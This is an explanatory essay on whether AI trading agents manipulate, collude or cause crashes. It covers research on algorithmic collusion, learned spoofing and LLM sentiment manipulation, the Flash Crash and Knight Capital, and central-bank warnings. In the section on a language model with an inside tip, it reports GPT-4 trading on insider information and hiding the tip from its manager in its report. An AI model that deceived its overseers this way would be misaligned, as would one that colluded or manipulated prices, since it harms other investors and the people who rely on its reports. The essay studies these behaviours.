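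Mitts and Talley also looked for signs that people trade on data breaches before companies disclose them. They studied put options, which gain value when a share price falls, and compared breached firms with similar firms in the same industry. Their main comparison covered 46 breaches and the two months before each disclosure. Converted from logarithms, their results imply that breached firms had about 1.4 to 2.1 times as many outstanding put options as the matched firms, and 1.7 to 3.6 times as much trading in them, depending on the matching method. Some of the trading volume estimates were not statistically significant. The bets may also have been small, because the average volume in their data corresponds to only about five contracts.

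*Informed Trading Surrounding Data Breaches in Options Markets* (Piccotti and Wang, 2019) also found unusual trading, starting roughly nine months and three months before disclosure. This is reasonable evidence that somebody trades on breaches early, but the traders may be employees rather than hackers. A former executive of the credit agency Equifax sold nearly $1 million of its shares about a week before the company disclosed its 2017 breach, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insider Trading and Disclosure* (2019).

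Mitts and Robert Jackson, a former member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, later argued that some traders knew in advance about Hamas's attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Trading on terror* (2023), reports a sharp rise in short selling of a New York-listed fund of Israeli shares days before the attack, and similar increases for dozens of companies traded in Tel Aviv.

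In the Tel Aviv part of their argument, Jackson and Mitts mistook prices in agorot (hundredths of a shekel) for prices in shekels. The possible profit on one bank's shares was 32 million shekels (about $9 million), not about three billion, according to Ynetnews' *Tel Aviv bourse says no unusual trading ahead of Oct 7*. L'Orient Today reported that the exchange also said an Israeli bank it knew had taken the position. Israel's securities regulator found that short positions in Tel Aviv had fallen on average before the attack, according to Globes' *ISA*.

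Jackson and Mitts corrected the error but stood by their finding about the New York fund, where short sales made up nearly all trading on 2 October. ABC 17 News pointed out that the Israeli regulator had not examined that fund. But critics cited in Axios' *Criticism mounts of professors' controversial Hamas short-selling claims* (2023) found that short sales also exceeded 90% of trading that day in similar funds for Canada, Brazil, Norway and several other countries. They suggested that investors were making routine end-of-quarter adjustments. That explanation seems more likely than advance knowledge of the attack, though it does not rule out that a few traders knew.

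## Do AI traders learn to manipulate or collude without being told to?

In most of the cases so far, a person decided to deceive other investors. A program that learns from its own profits might learn to do the same without being told to. Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a program that manipulated a simulated price, but its reward formula encouraged manipulation, and it had no rivals that were also learning. When several learning programs trade in the same market, they may also stop competing and behave like a cartel without any agreement. Economists call this algorithmic collusion.

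### Why it pays to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, looked for collusion in a simulated market. In each period a new asset appears, people trade it once, and it pays out its true value. Two speculators know that value in advance. A noise trader buys or sells a random amount for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Other investors ignore news about the asset, buying when the price is below its usual value and selling when it is above. A market maker, a firm that trades with everyone else, sets the price. It sees the combined orders of the speculators and the noise trader, but not who placed each one.

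Suppose that the asset usually pays $1 and both speculators learn that this one will pay $2. In the main version of the market, each unit they buy raises the price by about 0.2 cents. If the noise trader does nothing, the model's formulas give these results:

| | First buys | Second buys | Price | First's profit | Second's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 | 167 | $1.67 | $55.56 | $55.56 |
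| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 125 | 125 | $1.50 | $62.50 | $62.50 |
| Only the second holds back | 188 | 125 | $1.63 | $70.31 | $46.88 |

The two do best together if each buys 125 units. But each can then gain at the other's expense by buying more, and if both do, they are back to competing. Human cartels usually have to communicate to keep such a bargain.

Dou and colleagues count an outcome as collusive if the speculators earn more than they would by competing, and if each could make a quick gain by trading more heavily while the other paid for it. Neither condition refers to an agreement or an intention. They measure the degree of collusion like this:

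collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 under full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. In the example, a perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more than two competitors do, so the index can be high even when the gain is modest.

### How the programs learned

In the experiments, Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with a score for every order it could send in every situation it could face. A situation consists of the previous asset's price and true value, plus the current asset's value. With 31 price levels, ten possible values for each asset and 15 order sizes, the table holds 46,500 scores. Each program has no access to its rival's orders and starts with no model of how the market works.

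After each trade, it updates one score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit just made + ρ × best score in the next situation)

In the main experiments, α is 0.01, so a single result changes a score only slightly, and ρ is 0.95, so profits in the next period count almost as much as profits now. The programs mostly send random orders at first, which lets them try every option, and later almost always send the order with the highest score. A run ends once neither program has changed its strategy for a million periods in a row, and each experiment has 1,000 runs.

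When the noise trader's orders were tiny, the programs reached an average index of about 0.75, and their profits were about 10% higher than if they had competed. By the formulas behind the table, the price in the example would then rise to about $1.58 instead of $1.67, making it a poorer guide to the asset's value.

### Holding back until the price jumps

In the market with little noise, the programs learned a price-trigger strategy. Each sends small orders as long as the previous price moved only moderately in response to the asset's value. If the price moved further, which probably means somebody traded heavily, both programs trade heavily in the next period. This wipes out the extra profit from small orders for a while, so neither program gains overall by being the first to trade heavily.

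Dou and colleagues tested for this after training by adding an unexpected order that pushed the price against the programs. When the extra order was only 0.25% of a program's usual order, nothing changed afterwards. Extra orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led the programs to trade more heavily in the next period, by similar amounts, and still somewhat more heavily in the period after that. In another test, they forced one program to trade heavily for a single period. It earned more than usual in that period and its rival earned less, and then both traded heavily and earned less. In the most convincing test, the programs could no longer observe the previous price, and the index fell to zero.

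A table of scores can arrive at this even though it contains no representation of a rival or a threat. Early on, when both programs trade at random, large orders earn the most and so get the highest scores. Once both programs act on those scores, they compete hard, profits fall, and the scores for large orders fall too. Occasional random orders then show that small orders do better when the previous price moved only moderately. When both programs send small orders in that situation, the price again moves only moderately, so the situation repeats and the scores for small orders keep rising. The punishment occurs because large orders still have the highest score after a large price move.

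### Giving up a good strategy after bad luck

When there is a lot of noise, the programs can't infer much about what a rival did from the previous price, so the price trigger stops working. The programs still earned more than competitors would because they discarded heavy trading too early, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning.

If the noise trader happens to buy 100 units at the same moment as the speculators, the price rises by an extra 20 cents. That costs a program that bought 188 units $37.50 and one that bought 125 units $25, so bad luck costs more on a large order. After a big loss, the program gives the large order a low score and stops using it, so it never collects the results that would correct the score. A score inflated by good luck does get corrected, because the program keeps using that order until the average comes back down. Over millions of periods, both programs drift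 towards small orders, and they profit because they both do so.

The same tests gave different results here. After an unexpected order, neither program changed its trading. When one program was made to trade heavily for a period, it earned more than usual and its rival did not respond, yet it then went straight back to small orders. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The second label fits because the program could make more money immediately by trading more but does not learn to do so.

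Which mechanism appears depends on how much the price reveals about the speculators' orders. Price triggers arise only when there is little noise and many investors ignore the news. If few investors ignore the news, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives. The speculators must then trade cautiously to avoid revealing their information, so random orders dominate the price and over-pruning becomes the main mechanism at any noise level. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank conference, adds that when many investors ignore the news, the programs collude at low and high levels of noise but not in between.

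When Dou and colleagues added speculators, up to a total of nine, the index generally fell for both kinds of collusion. Placing more weight on future profits strengthens the price trigger, as one would expect of a strategy that gives up money now for more later, but hardly affects over-pruning. The problem is awkward to fix because limiting what programs can remember might prevent price triggers but could make over-pruning worse.

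### Who pays

The speculators' profits come from the other traders, since the market maker roughly breaks even. The table shows average profits and losses per period in four of the simulated markets.

| Market | Each speculator | Investors who ignore the news | Noise trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many such investors, little noise | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| Many such investors, much noise | +54 | −88 | −20 |
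| Many such investors, extreme noise | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| Few such investors, some noise | +0.54 | negligible | −1.08 |

In the Wharton interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein said that noise traders become the main source of the profits once a market is very noisy. In the simulations with many investors who ignore the news, this is true only when noise is extreme. When noise is high but not extreme, those investors still bear about four-fifths of the losses. Goldstein compared them to private investors who study charts to bet on price reversals.

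Most of this money would change hands without any collusion, because the speculators know the asset's value and the other traders don't. If collusion adds about 10%, roughly 49 of the 54 in the first row comes from knowing more and 5 from collusion. That loss is contained and spread over many people, who would probably never notice it. Collusion also makes prices less accurate and the market less liquid, which matters more if other traders already find it hard to buy and sell.

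### Traders that plan ahead

The programs in these experiments only reacted to past results. The same three economists have since studied programs that also plan, predicting how an order placed now will change the situations they face later. Dou (2026) presented this research in March in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) brought it to a wider audience in October.

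The new market contains positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price is rising and sell because it is falling. Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $10 to $11. The informed speculators keep buying after the price reaches $11. Feedback investors see the rise and buy too, which pushes the price to $13. The speculators sell to them on the way back down to $11, and whoever bought near the top has lost almost $2 a share. This resembles a pump-and-dump, except that it starts from real news and several traders do it together. Other traders could stop it by selling as soon as the price passes $11, but in the model they have limited means.

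Coordinating a bubble is harder than holding back. Once the price is far too high, each speculator wants to sell before the others do, so the plan tends to fail just when it should become profitable. And if one speculator defects before a large bubble has formed, the others have little means of punishing it. Dou reports that the planning programs overcame both problems without communicating, by using price triggers that build on one another. They converged on creating and exploiting bubbles when feedback trading was strong, and they could do the same in reverse by driving a price too low.

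De Long and colleagues showed in 1990 that rational speculators may find it profitable to follow and amplify a trend for a while when they expect others to chase it. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for learning agents that trade in a market where a formula sets the price. The new finding from the planning experiments is that separate programs can learn to do this jointly by trial and error. Goldstein considers this more worrying than the earlier result of collusion by holding back, because it makes prices swing further than the news justifies, whereas holding back makes them move too little.

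Jonathan Hall, then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, that trading programs built on neural networks might learn to amplify shocks because doing so is profitable. In April 2025 the committee described, in *Financial Stability in Focus*, how a model could learn that market stress brings opportunities for profit and then act to make stress more likely. Nobody would have to program that goal, since it would follow from rewarding profit alone.

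The planning experiments come close to this, because the programs profit from a price swing they helped create. A market-wide crisis would be much harder to learn from. Crises are rare, so a program that learns from real trading would encounter very few, although a firm could add as many as it liked to a training simulation. The program would also need to place orders large enough to affect the market and end up on the winning side of a fall it could not control.

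### What the designers had built in

A learner can discover only strategies that its simulated market allows and its reward favours. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, David Byrd first put a hand-coded spoofing program into a simulated market. He then replaced it with a learner whose only reward was profit, and the learner arrived at spoofing as its best strategy. But spoofing could be profitable only because Byrd had included ten traders who relied on the order book.

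He also prevented the spoofing by training a second program to recognise it and lowering the learner's reward whenever its behaviour looked similar. The learner stopped spoofing and still made a profit, though a smaller one. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) later used spoofing that emerges among trading agents as the test case for a system of automated supervision.

A learner can use social media posts, as well as false orders, to influence other traders. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), a trading program controlled a small language model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2, that wrote posts for other simulated traders. The program learned to increase its profit by changing how positive or negative the posts were. Here too, the researchers had designed the other traders to respond to the posts and had given the program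 the means to write them.

Designers sometimes train a program to imitate misconduct. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) describes a "manipulator" trained on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. The program received a bonus each time it changed its holdings, which was meant to imitate traders who buy and sell rapidly to create a false impression of activity. It traded alone and its orders did not move the price, so it could not have manipulated the market. Its losses came in fewer but longer episodes than those of a trend-following program. The result may help regulators recognise this style of trading, but it cannot show that a profit-seeking program would adopt it.

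Other trading programs learn to compete. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, studied programs that act as market makers and earn the difference between the prices at which they buy and sell. One sought its own profit, another tried to reduce its opponent's profit, and a third could shift between the two aims. The second program won a large share of the trading by offering better prices, which helped everyone who traded with it. When the third shared the market with profit-seeking programs, it leaned towards seeking its own profit and reduced theirs less than the second program did.

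This is useful evidence against the idea that learning programs always end up in a cartel. It does not contradict Dou and colleagues, whose speculators trade on private information and all have the same objective. It would also be surprising if a program rewarded for hurting its rival cooperated with it. Together, the experiments suggest that the outcome depends heavily on what the programs are rewarded for and which traders they face.

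### A language model with an inside tip

A language model can give its manager a false explanation of its trades, which a Q-learning program cannot do because it only chooses order sizes. The best-known demonstration is the GPT-4 test mentioned earlier, by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The model managed a simulated portfolio for a struggling company. Its manager demanded better results, and the model's search for promising trades failed. Then a colleague gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. The model knew that management disapproved of insider trading.

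GPT-4 bought the shares in about three-quarters of the runs. When it reported to the manager, it usually left out the tip and cited market trends or a similar reason. It had often written in its private reasoning that the tip was inside information. It traded on the tip less often when the researchers removed some of the pressure.

Nobody told the model to break the law or lie. But the researchers arranged the tip, the pressure and the lack of other good trades, because they were testing whether such behaviour was possible, not how common it is.

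In a comparable test, *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti et al., 2024) asked several language models, some newer than GPT-4, to play the head of a financial firm who could use customers' money to pay the firm's debts. Some models were much more willing to do so than others. Most responded to incentives roughly as economists would expect, for example by becoming more careful when the scenario included stricter regulation. This is mildly reassuring because it means that rules and instructions have an effect. It also means that the same model may behave differently at a firm that stresses profit and says little about the law.

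### Would real traders do the same?

Some critics, such as the fund manager and writer Aaron Brown, object to the word "collusion." Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in 44 pages. He pointed out that colluding normally means having a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues state at the outset that their programs have none. He is right about ordinary usage, and whether a court could punish such conduct is a separate question. But the investors who trade with the programs get worse prices whatever the conduct is called. The word fits the price trigger better than over-pruning, where each program makes a mistake that happens to help the other.

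A more serious objection is that the simulations leave out most of what makes real trading competitive. Both speculators know the asset's exact value, they choose among 15 order sizes, and no new rival ever arrives. In an earlier version of the work, Dou and colleagues required all the programs to use the same algorithm with identical settings. They said this similarity helped collusion but wasn't necessary for it, and they later tried programs that learned at different speeds.

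Learning also took a long time. At one trade a second, day and night, the quickest experiment would take about 230 days and the slowest almost 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulations before using them in live markets, as makers of self-driving cars do. That solves the time problem but creates another. In the experiments, the programs learned together and adapted to each other over millions of periods. Rival funds train their programs separately and keep their methods secret, so the programs would not have adapted to each other before trading in the same market. They might still collude if they came from the same supplier or kept learning after the funds put them to work.

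Goldstein is more confident that the results should carry over to real markets. He argues that experiments on people are hard to generalise because people may behave differently in a laboratory, whereas AI agents do not know the difference. This is persuasive for a table of scores, but less so for language models, some of which can recognise that they are being tested. In either case, the main doubt is that the simulated market may differ from a real one, even if the program behaves identically in both. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers cannot yet check the results against market data, because they do not know which traders use which algorithms.

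More capable programs would probably make some kinds of collusion less likely and others more likely. Over-pruning depends on traders that overlook an easy profit, so a better learner should find it and start competing. Dou and colleagues doubted that anyone would upgrade, since the others would then upgrade too and all of them would earn less. But each fund gains by upgrading first, which is the same temptation that breaks up cartels, and trading firms spend heavily on such advantages. Price triggers and jointly built bubbles, however, depend on looking ahead, which a more capable trader should do better.

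## Can many AI traders cause a crash that none of them intends?

A cartel lasts because its members gain from it, but in a crash many of the traders who push the price down lose money by selling. Some sell because they expect others to, and some because their lenders force them to. Herding, in which many traders make the same move at the same time, is most dangerous when it sets off forced sales, because those continue even if every seller thinks the price is already too low.

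### How a fall feeds itself

Suppose a fund holds $100 million of shares, bought with $20 million from its investors and $80 million in loans. Its lender requires that the loans never exceed 80% of the shares' value. Bad news lowers the price by 5%, so the shares are now worth $95 million, the investors' stake is down to $15 million, and the loans equal 84% of the shares' value. With a $15 million stake, the fund may hold only $75 million of shares, so it must sell $20 million worth, about a fifth of its holdings, to repay part of the loans.

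That sale lowers the price again, which forces another sale. The table shows what happens to the fund in two markets. In the ordinary market, each $1 million of sales lowers the price by 0.1%. In the thin market, other traders have withdrawn most of their offers to buy, so each $1 million of sales lowers the price by 0.4%.

| | Ordinary market: fund sells | Price afterwards | Thin market: fund sells | Price afterwards |
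|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | – | $95.0 | – | $95.0 |
| First forced sale | $20.0m | $93.1 | $20.0m | $87.4 |
| Second | $6.0m | $92.5 | $24.0m | $79.0 |
| Third | $1.6m | $92.4 | $17.3m | $73.5 |
| Fourth | $0.4m | $92.4 | $6.5m | $71.6 |
| All later sales | $0.1m | $92.3 | $2.0m | $71.1 |

In the ordinary market, each sale is much smaller than the last, and the 5% fall grows to about 8%. In the thin market, the second sale is larger than the first, and the price falls by 29%. The fall stops there mainly because the fund has few shares left to sell, and by then its investors have lost 87% of their money.

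The example assumes that nobody buys as the price drops. In practice, bargain hunters usually do, so most 5% falls go no further. A fall is more dangerous when the potential buyers also have loans to repay, or stay away because they don't know why the price is falling.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known crash involving trading programs lasted only minutes. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account of it in September 2010. Prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greece's debts, and offers to buy were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever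 the price. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

The program's rule treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. Fast trading firms, which hold contracts only briefly, bought many of the first contracts the program sold and soon wanted to get rid of them. With few other buyers, they passed the contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

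The futures fell about 3% in four minutes and another 1.7% in the next 15 seconds. By then, offers to buy were less than 1% of what they had been that morning. The exchange paused trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

Shares fell too. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading because the prices looked wrong, and some orders were matched with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use. A few shares of well-known companies changed hands for one cent, and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was at one point almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its previous close. Most prices had recovered by 3:00 p.m., and the index ended the day down 3.2%. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, but they did not cancel less extreme trades,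 such as a sale at a 30% discount.

People still argue about the cause. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the company's sale made up only 1.3% of the day's volume in those contracts. By the square-root law, an order of that size moves the price by about a tenth of a typical day's change. Even if the price typically moved 2% a day, the order would have moved it only about 0.2%, and the actual fall in those few minutes was roughly 20 times as large. The order's size can therefore explain the crash only in combination with its speed and the shortage of buyers.

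*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses records of individual trades to show that fast trading firms traded during the crash much as they had on the three previous days. The firms did not start the crash, but because they normally resell what they buy quickly, they gave the market little support as prices fell.

In 2015, American authorities blamed part of the crash on spoofing and charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing false orders in the same futures. On the day of the crash, his program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them as it changed, so that nobody would accept them. At times these orders made up more than a fifth of all sell orders in the book. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and later received a year of home confinement.

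However, Sarao switched the program off just before the steepest part of the fall, and he had spoofed on many other days without a crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, concluded that he was highly unlikely to have caused this crash. They blamed the state of the market and the way the company carried out its sale. Sarao's spoofing may have slightly weakened a market that was already fragile.

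The company's program correctly followed a fixed rule and was not an AI agent. A more capable program might have detected the price collapse and slowed its selling, unless it was rewarded only for finishing the sale.

### Would AI traders all sell at once?

Traders can herd without using the same software if they follow the same rule. In 1987, to limit their losses, many large American investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling index futures as prices fell. On 19 October the Dow fell by 22.6%, and these investors did a large share of the selling. AI might make such overlaps more common, because many firms build their agents on the same few language models and feed them the same news. An Anthropic study mentioned earlier found that agents sharing a model tend to make similar choices. Trading agents could also act on the news within seconds, leaving less time for anyone to step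 in.

The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier worries more about how people would respond. His paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), which he presented in August at the central bankers' annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, argues that AI agents may learn to predict people while people remain unable to predict the agents. Suppose a share falls from $100 to $90 without any news. A trader who knows that an indebted fund had to sell will buy at $90 and wait for the price to recover. If AI agents sold for reasons she cannot work out, she can't tell whether $90 is cheap. The price might also drop to $80 before it recovers, and her employer may not let her wait that long. So she doesn't buy, and the next sale pushes the price down further.

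This mechanism does not require the agents to herd, or even to be wrong about the share. The argument is theoretical and concerns an extreme case, as Brunnermeier acknowledges. He thinks that AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh its risks, and that AI might make flash crashes easier to understand.

The Chicago economist Raghuram Rajan replied at the same meeting in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, asking whether an AI might keep calm and go on buying when people panic. He thought that correlated behaviour might be the greatest danger, with portfolio insurance as the precedent, but he doubted that AI models were so alike. As an informal test, he had asked three models to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly, and they produced three quite different verses. This is weak evidence about how AIs would trade, because there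 are many good ways to rewrite a nursery rhyme and far fewer sensible responses to the news that a bank has failed.

Rajan also pointed out that finance already has ways to deal with people whose decisions nobody can explain, such as demanding collateral and limiting how much they borrow. These would work on AI agents too. But collateral rules protect the lender by making the borrower sell, as the fund in the example had to, and those sales can make a general fall in prices worse.

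### Experiments on herding

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, tested whether AI investors would cause a run on a simulated investment fund. Each investor decided, without consulting the others, whether to stay in the fund or withdraw. With very weak investments, the fund failed whatever the investors did, and with very strong ones, it survived even if everyone left. Between these extremes, it survived if the investors stayed and failed if they all left, so each investor's best choice depended on what it expected the others to do.

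The researchers compared AI investors that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the collusion experiments, with language models that reasoned from a written description of the situation.

| State of the fund's investments | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | All left | None left |
| In between | All left | Some left and some stayed |

The Q-learning investors ran from a healthy fund because of their results in training. Suppose that leaving always pays $1, while staying pays $2 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. Staying pays more on average, at $1.80. But if a program gives its latest result as much weight as everything before it, one failure cuts its score for staying from $1.80 to $0.90. That is less than the $1 for leaving, so the program leaves every time from then on. This mistake, which made all the investors poorer,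 is the same as the over-pruning that made the programs richer in the collusion experiments.

Language models did not learn from past losses in this way, so those losses did not make them more likely to leave. Their difficulty was predicting what the others would do. Although they were identical and had the same instructions, some predicted that the others would stay and some predicted that they would leave. This is good evidence that copies of the same model don't always make the same decision, at least when the situation has no single right answer.

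Giving each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund made the models agree more, because it gave each of them a reason to choose one expectation over the other. That would help if they all stayed, but information that made the fund look weak could presumably lead them all to leave. The Q-learning investors ignored this kind of information.

Language models also herded less than people in an experiment by two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They gave the models a well-known laboratory test in which participants trade one after another. Each trader receives a private clue to an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied mostly on their own clue, while people more often followed the crowd or made other mistakes. But the models could herd when Hansen and Lee explicitly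 told them to maximise profit in a setting where following others was profitable. A fund would probably give its agent a similar instruction.

Neither experiment included the forced sales and withdrawal of buyers that make a real crash so steep. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working on a more realistic simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, described in its *Project Logos* (2026). The project will have language models manage portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. It aims to find out what makes the models' decisions more or less alike. As of June, the project had a design but no published results.

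### How far firms have gone

The best recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey on the subject by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. A firm could report several kinds of agent.

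| What the firm's agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within rules set in advance | 46% |
| Act, but with human approval for some actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The 2% figure represents about two firms. Most of the agents behind the 46% figure do not trade, and the most common types help with office work or write computer code. No more than 9% of firms used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments, or expected to within a year.

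JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which retells a Financial Times report. They are among the largest firms in banking and investment, so their caution matters more than that of a hundred small firms. The survey counts firms rather than money and relies on self-reports. One very large fund with an autonomous agent could move more money than all the cautious small firms together.

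Older kinds of automated trading are far more common. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning already accounts for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. Firms probably did not count these programs as agents, which would reconcile the two figures. Whether a program counts as an agent matters little in a crash, since the program that sold in 2010 only followed a rule.

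Firms also depend on the same suppliers. Outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that British firms considered most important, up from 35% two years earlier, and three providers accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships. 凤凰网 points out that one faulty software update could make several firms miscalculate their risks at the same time. Those firms might then sell together even if each keeps a person in charge of every trade, because those people would all be relying on the same wrong risk estimate.

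### The central banks' warnings

Central bankers have become more worried over the past year, mostly about future risks. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He said herding could become one. In November, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

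In a June speech, *Agents of change*, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden (2026), said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond in similar ways to the same trigger could make prices swing more in a crisis, especially if their goals had drifted from the ones their owners set. She wanted regulators to ask whether the system as a whole could observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm manages its models properly. She also raised the idea of a switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a collapse.

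Her most immediate concern, however, was cyberattacks. The firms in the October survey named worsening cyber risk as the most significant threat to the system from widespread AI use.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that AI agents could speed up the movement of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This could happen even if every agent did what its owner wanted. Suppose 100,000 customers of a bank each tell an agent to keep their savings somewhere safe. A worrying report about the bank appears at 9:00, and by 9:05 all the agents have tried to withdraw the money. The bank may not have enough cash to pay everyone at once. Some financial institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts.

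The committee judged that firms still made only limited use of agents in the functions most critical to the financial system, and the survey is consistent with that judgement. This limited use makes a crash started by AI agents unlikely for now. The committee wanted safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority.

Borrowing is a more immediate weakness. The Bank reported in July that leverage in equity markets had increased significantly, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). A fall in prices that began with a few AI agents, or without any AI, would therefore affect more funds whose lenders could force them to sell.

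## What stands in a manipulator's way?

An order to buy or sell shares must pass several checks before it becomes a trade, and other safeguards can limit or undo the damage afterwards. Regulators designed most of these protections for people and simple programs, but many work equally well on AI agents. For example, a limit on order size applies no matter who sends the order. The law on manipulation is less well suited to AI agents because it often depends on intent.

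### Before an order reaches the exchange

American brokers must collect each customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify their identity. An AI has no legal identity, so it needs a person or company to open an account for it. The check also gives investigators somebody to question later. But it identifies only the account's owner, not who or what chooses the trades, and a fraudster with a genuine passport will pass it. In the European Union, investment firms must also tell regulators which algorithm, if any, decided on each trade.

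The broker then checks the order itself. Under the market access rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders of unreasonable size or price, apparent duplicates, and orders that exceed the customer's or the broker's financial limit. These controls stop most people from making trades large enough to move prices much. In the earlier example, moving a large company's share price by 0.3% took $500 million, and a broker would refuse such an order from a customer with $1 million. The controls do little against spoofing, because each order may look reasonable on its own and the deception comes from the combination of orders.

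Margin is the deposit a customer must put down to trade with borrowed money. An ordinary American investor who buys shares on credit must pay at least half the price, so $1 million buys at most $2 million of shares. Large funds can borrow much more through derivatives. Archegos, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, used contracts with several banks to build very large positions in a few companies, and none of the banks knew the total. When the share prices fell in March 2021, the banks lost more than $10 billion between them, and in 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation.

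### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The market access rule had been in force for about a year when a faulty program got past the controls at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The best account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, it installed new code on seven of the eight computers that ran this program. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That computer still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether the old function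 still worked without it. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on.

When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders set off the old function on the eighth computer, which kept sending more and more orders to the exchanges. Staff looked for the fault while the program went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven computers that were working properly, and this caused the same fault on those computers too.

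In the roughly 45 minutes the program ran, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

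Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not act on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk depended on a person watching a screen that did not display the limits.

Most of Knight's checks on orders came before the faulty program, so they covered only the customers' ordinary orders. A check that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it could have caught the problem quickly, even if nobody understood the cause. A fixed limit at the last step also works on AI agents, even when their decisions are hard to explain, as long as the agents cannot change it.

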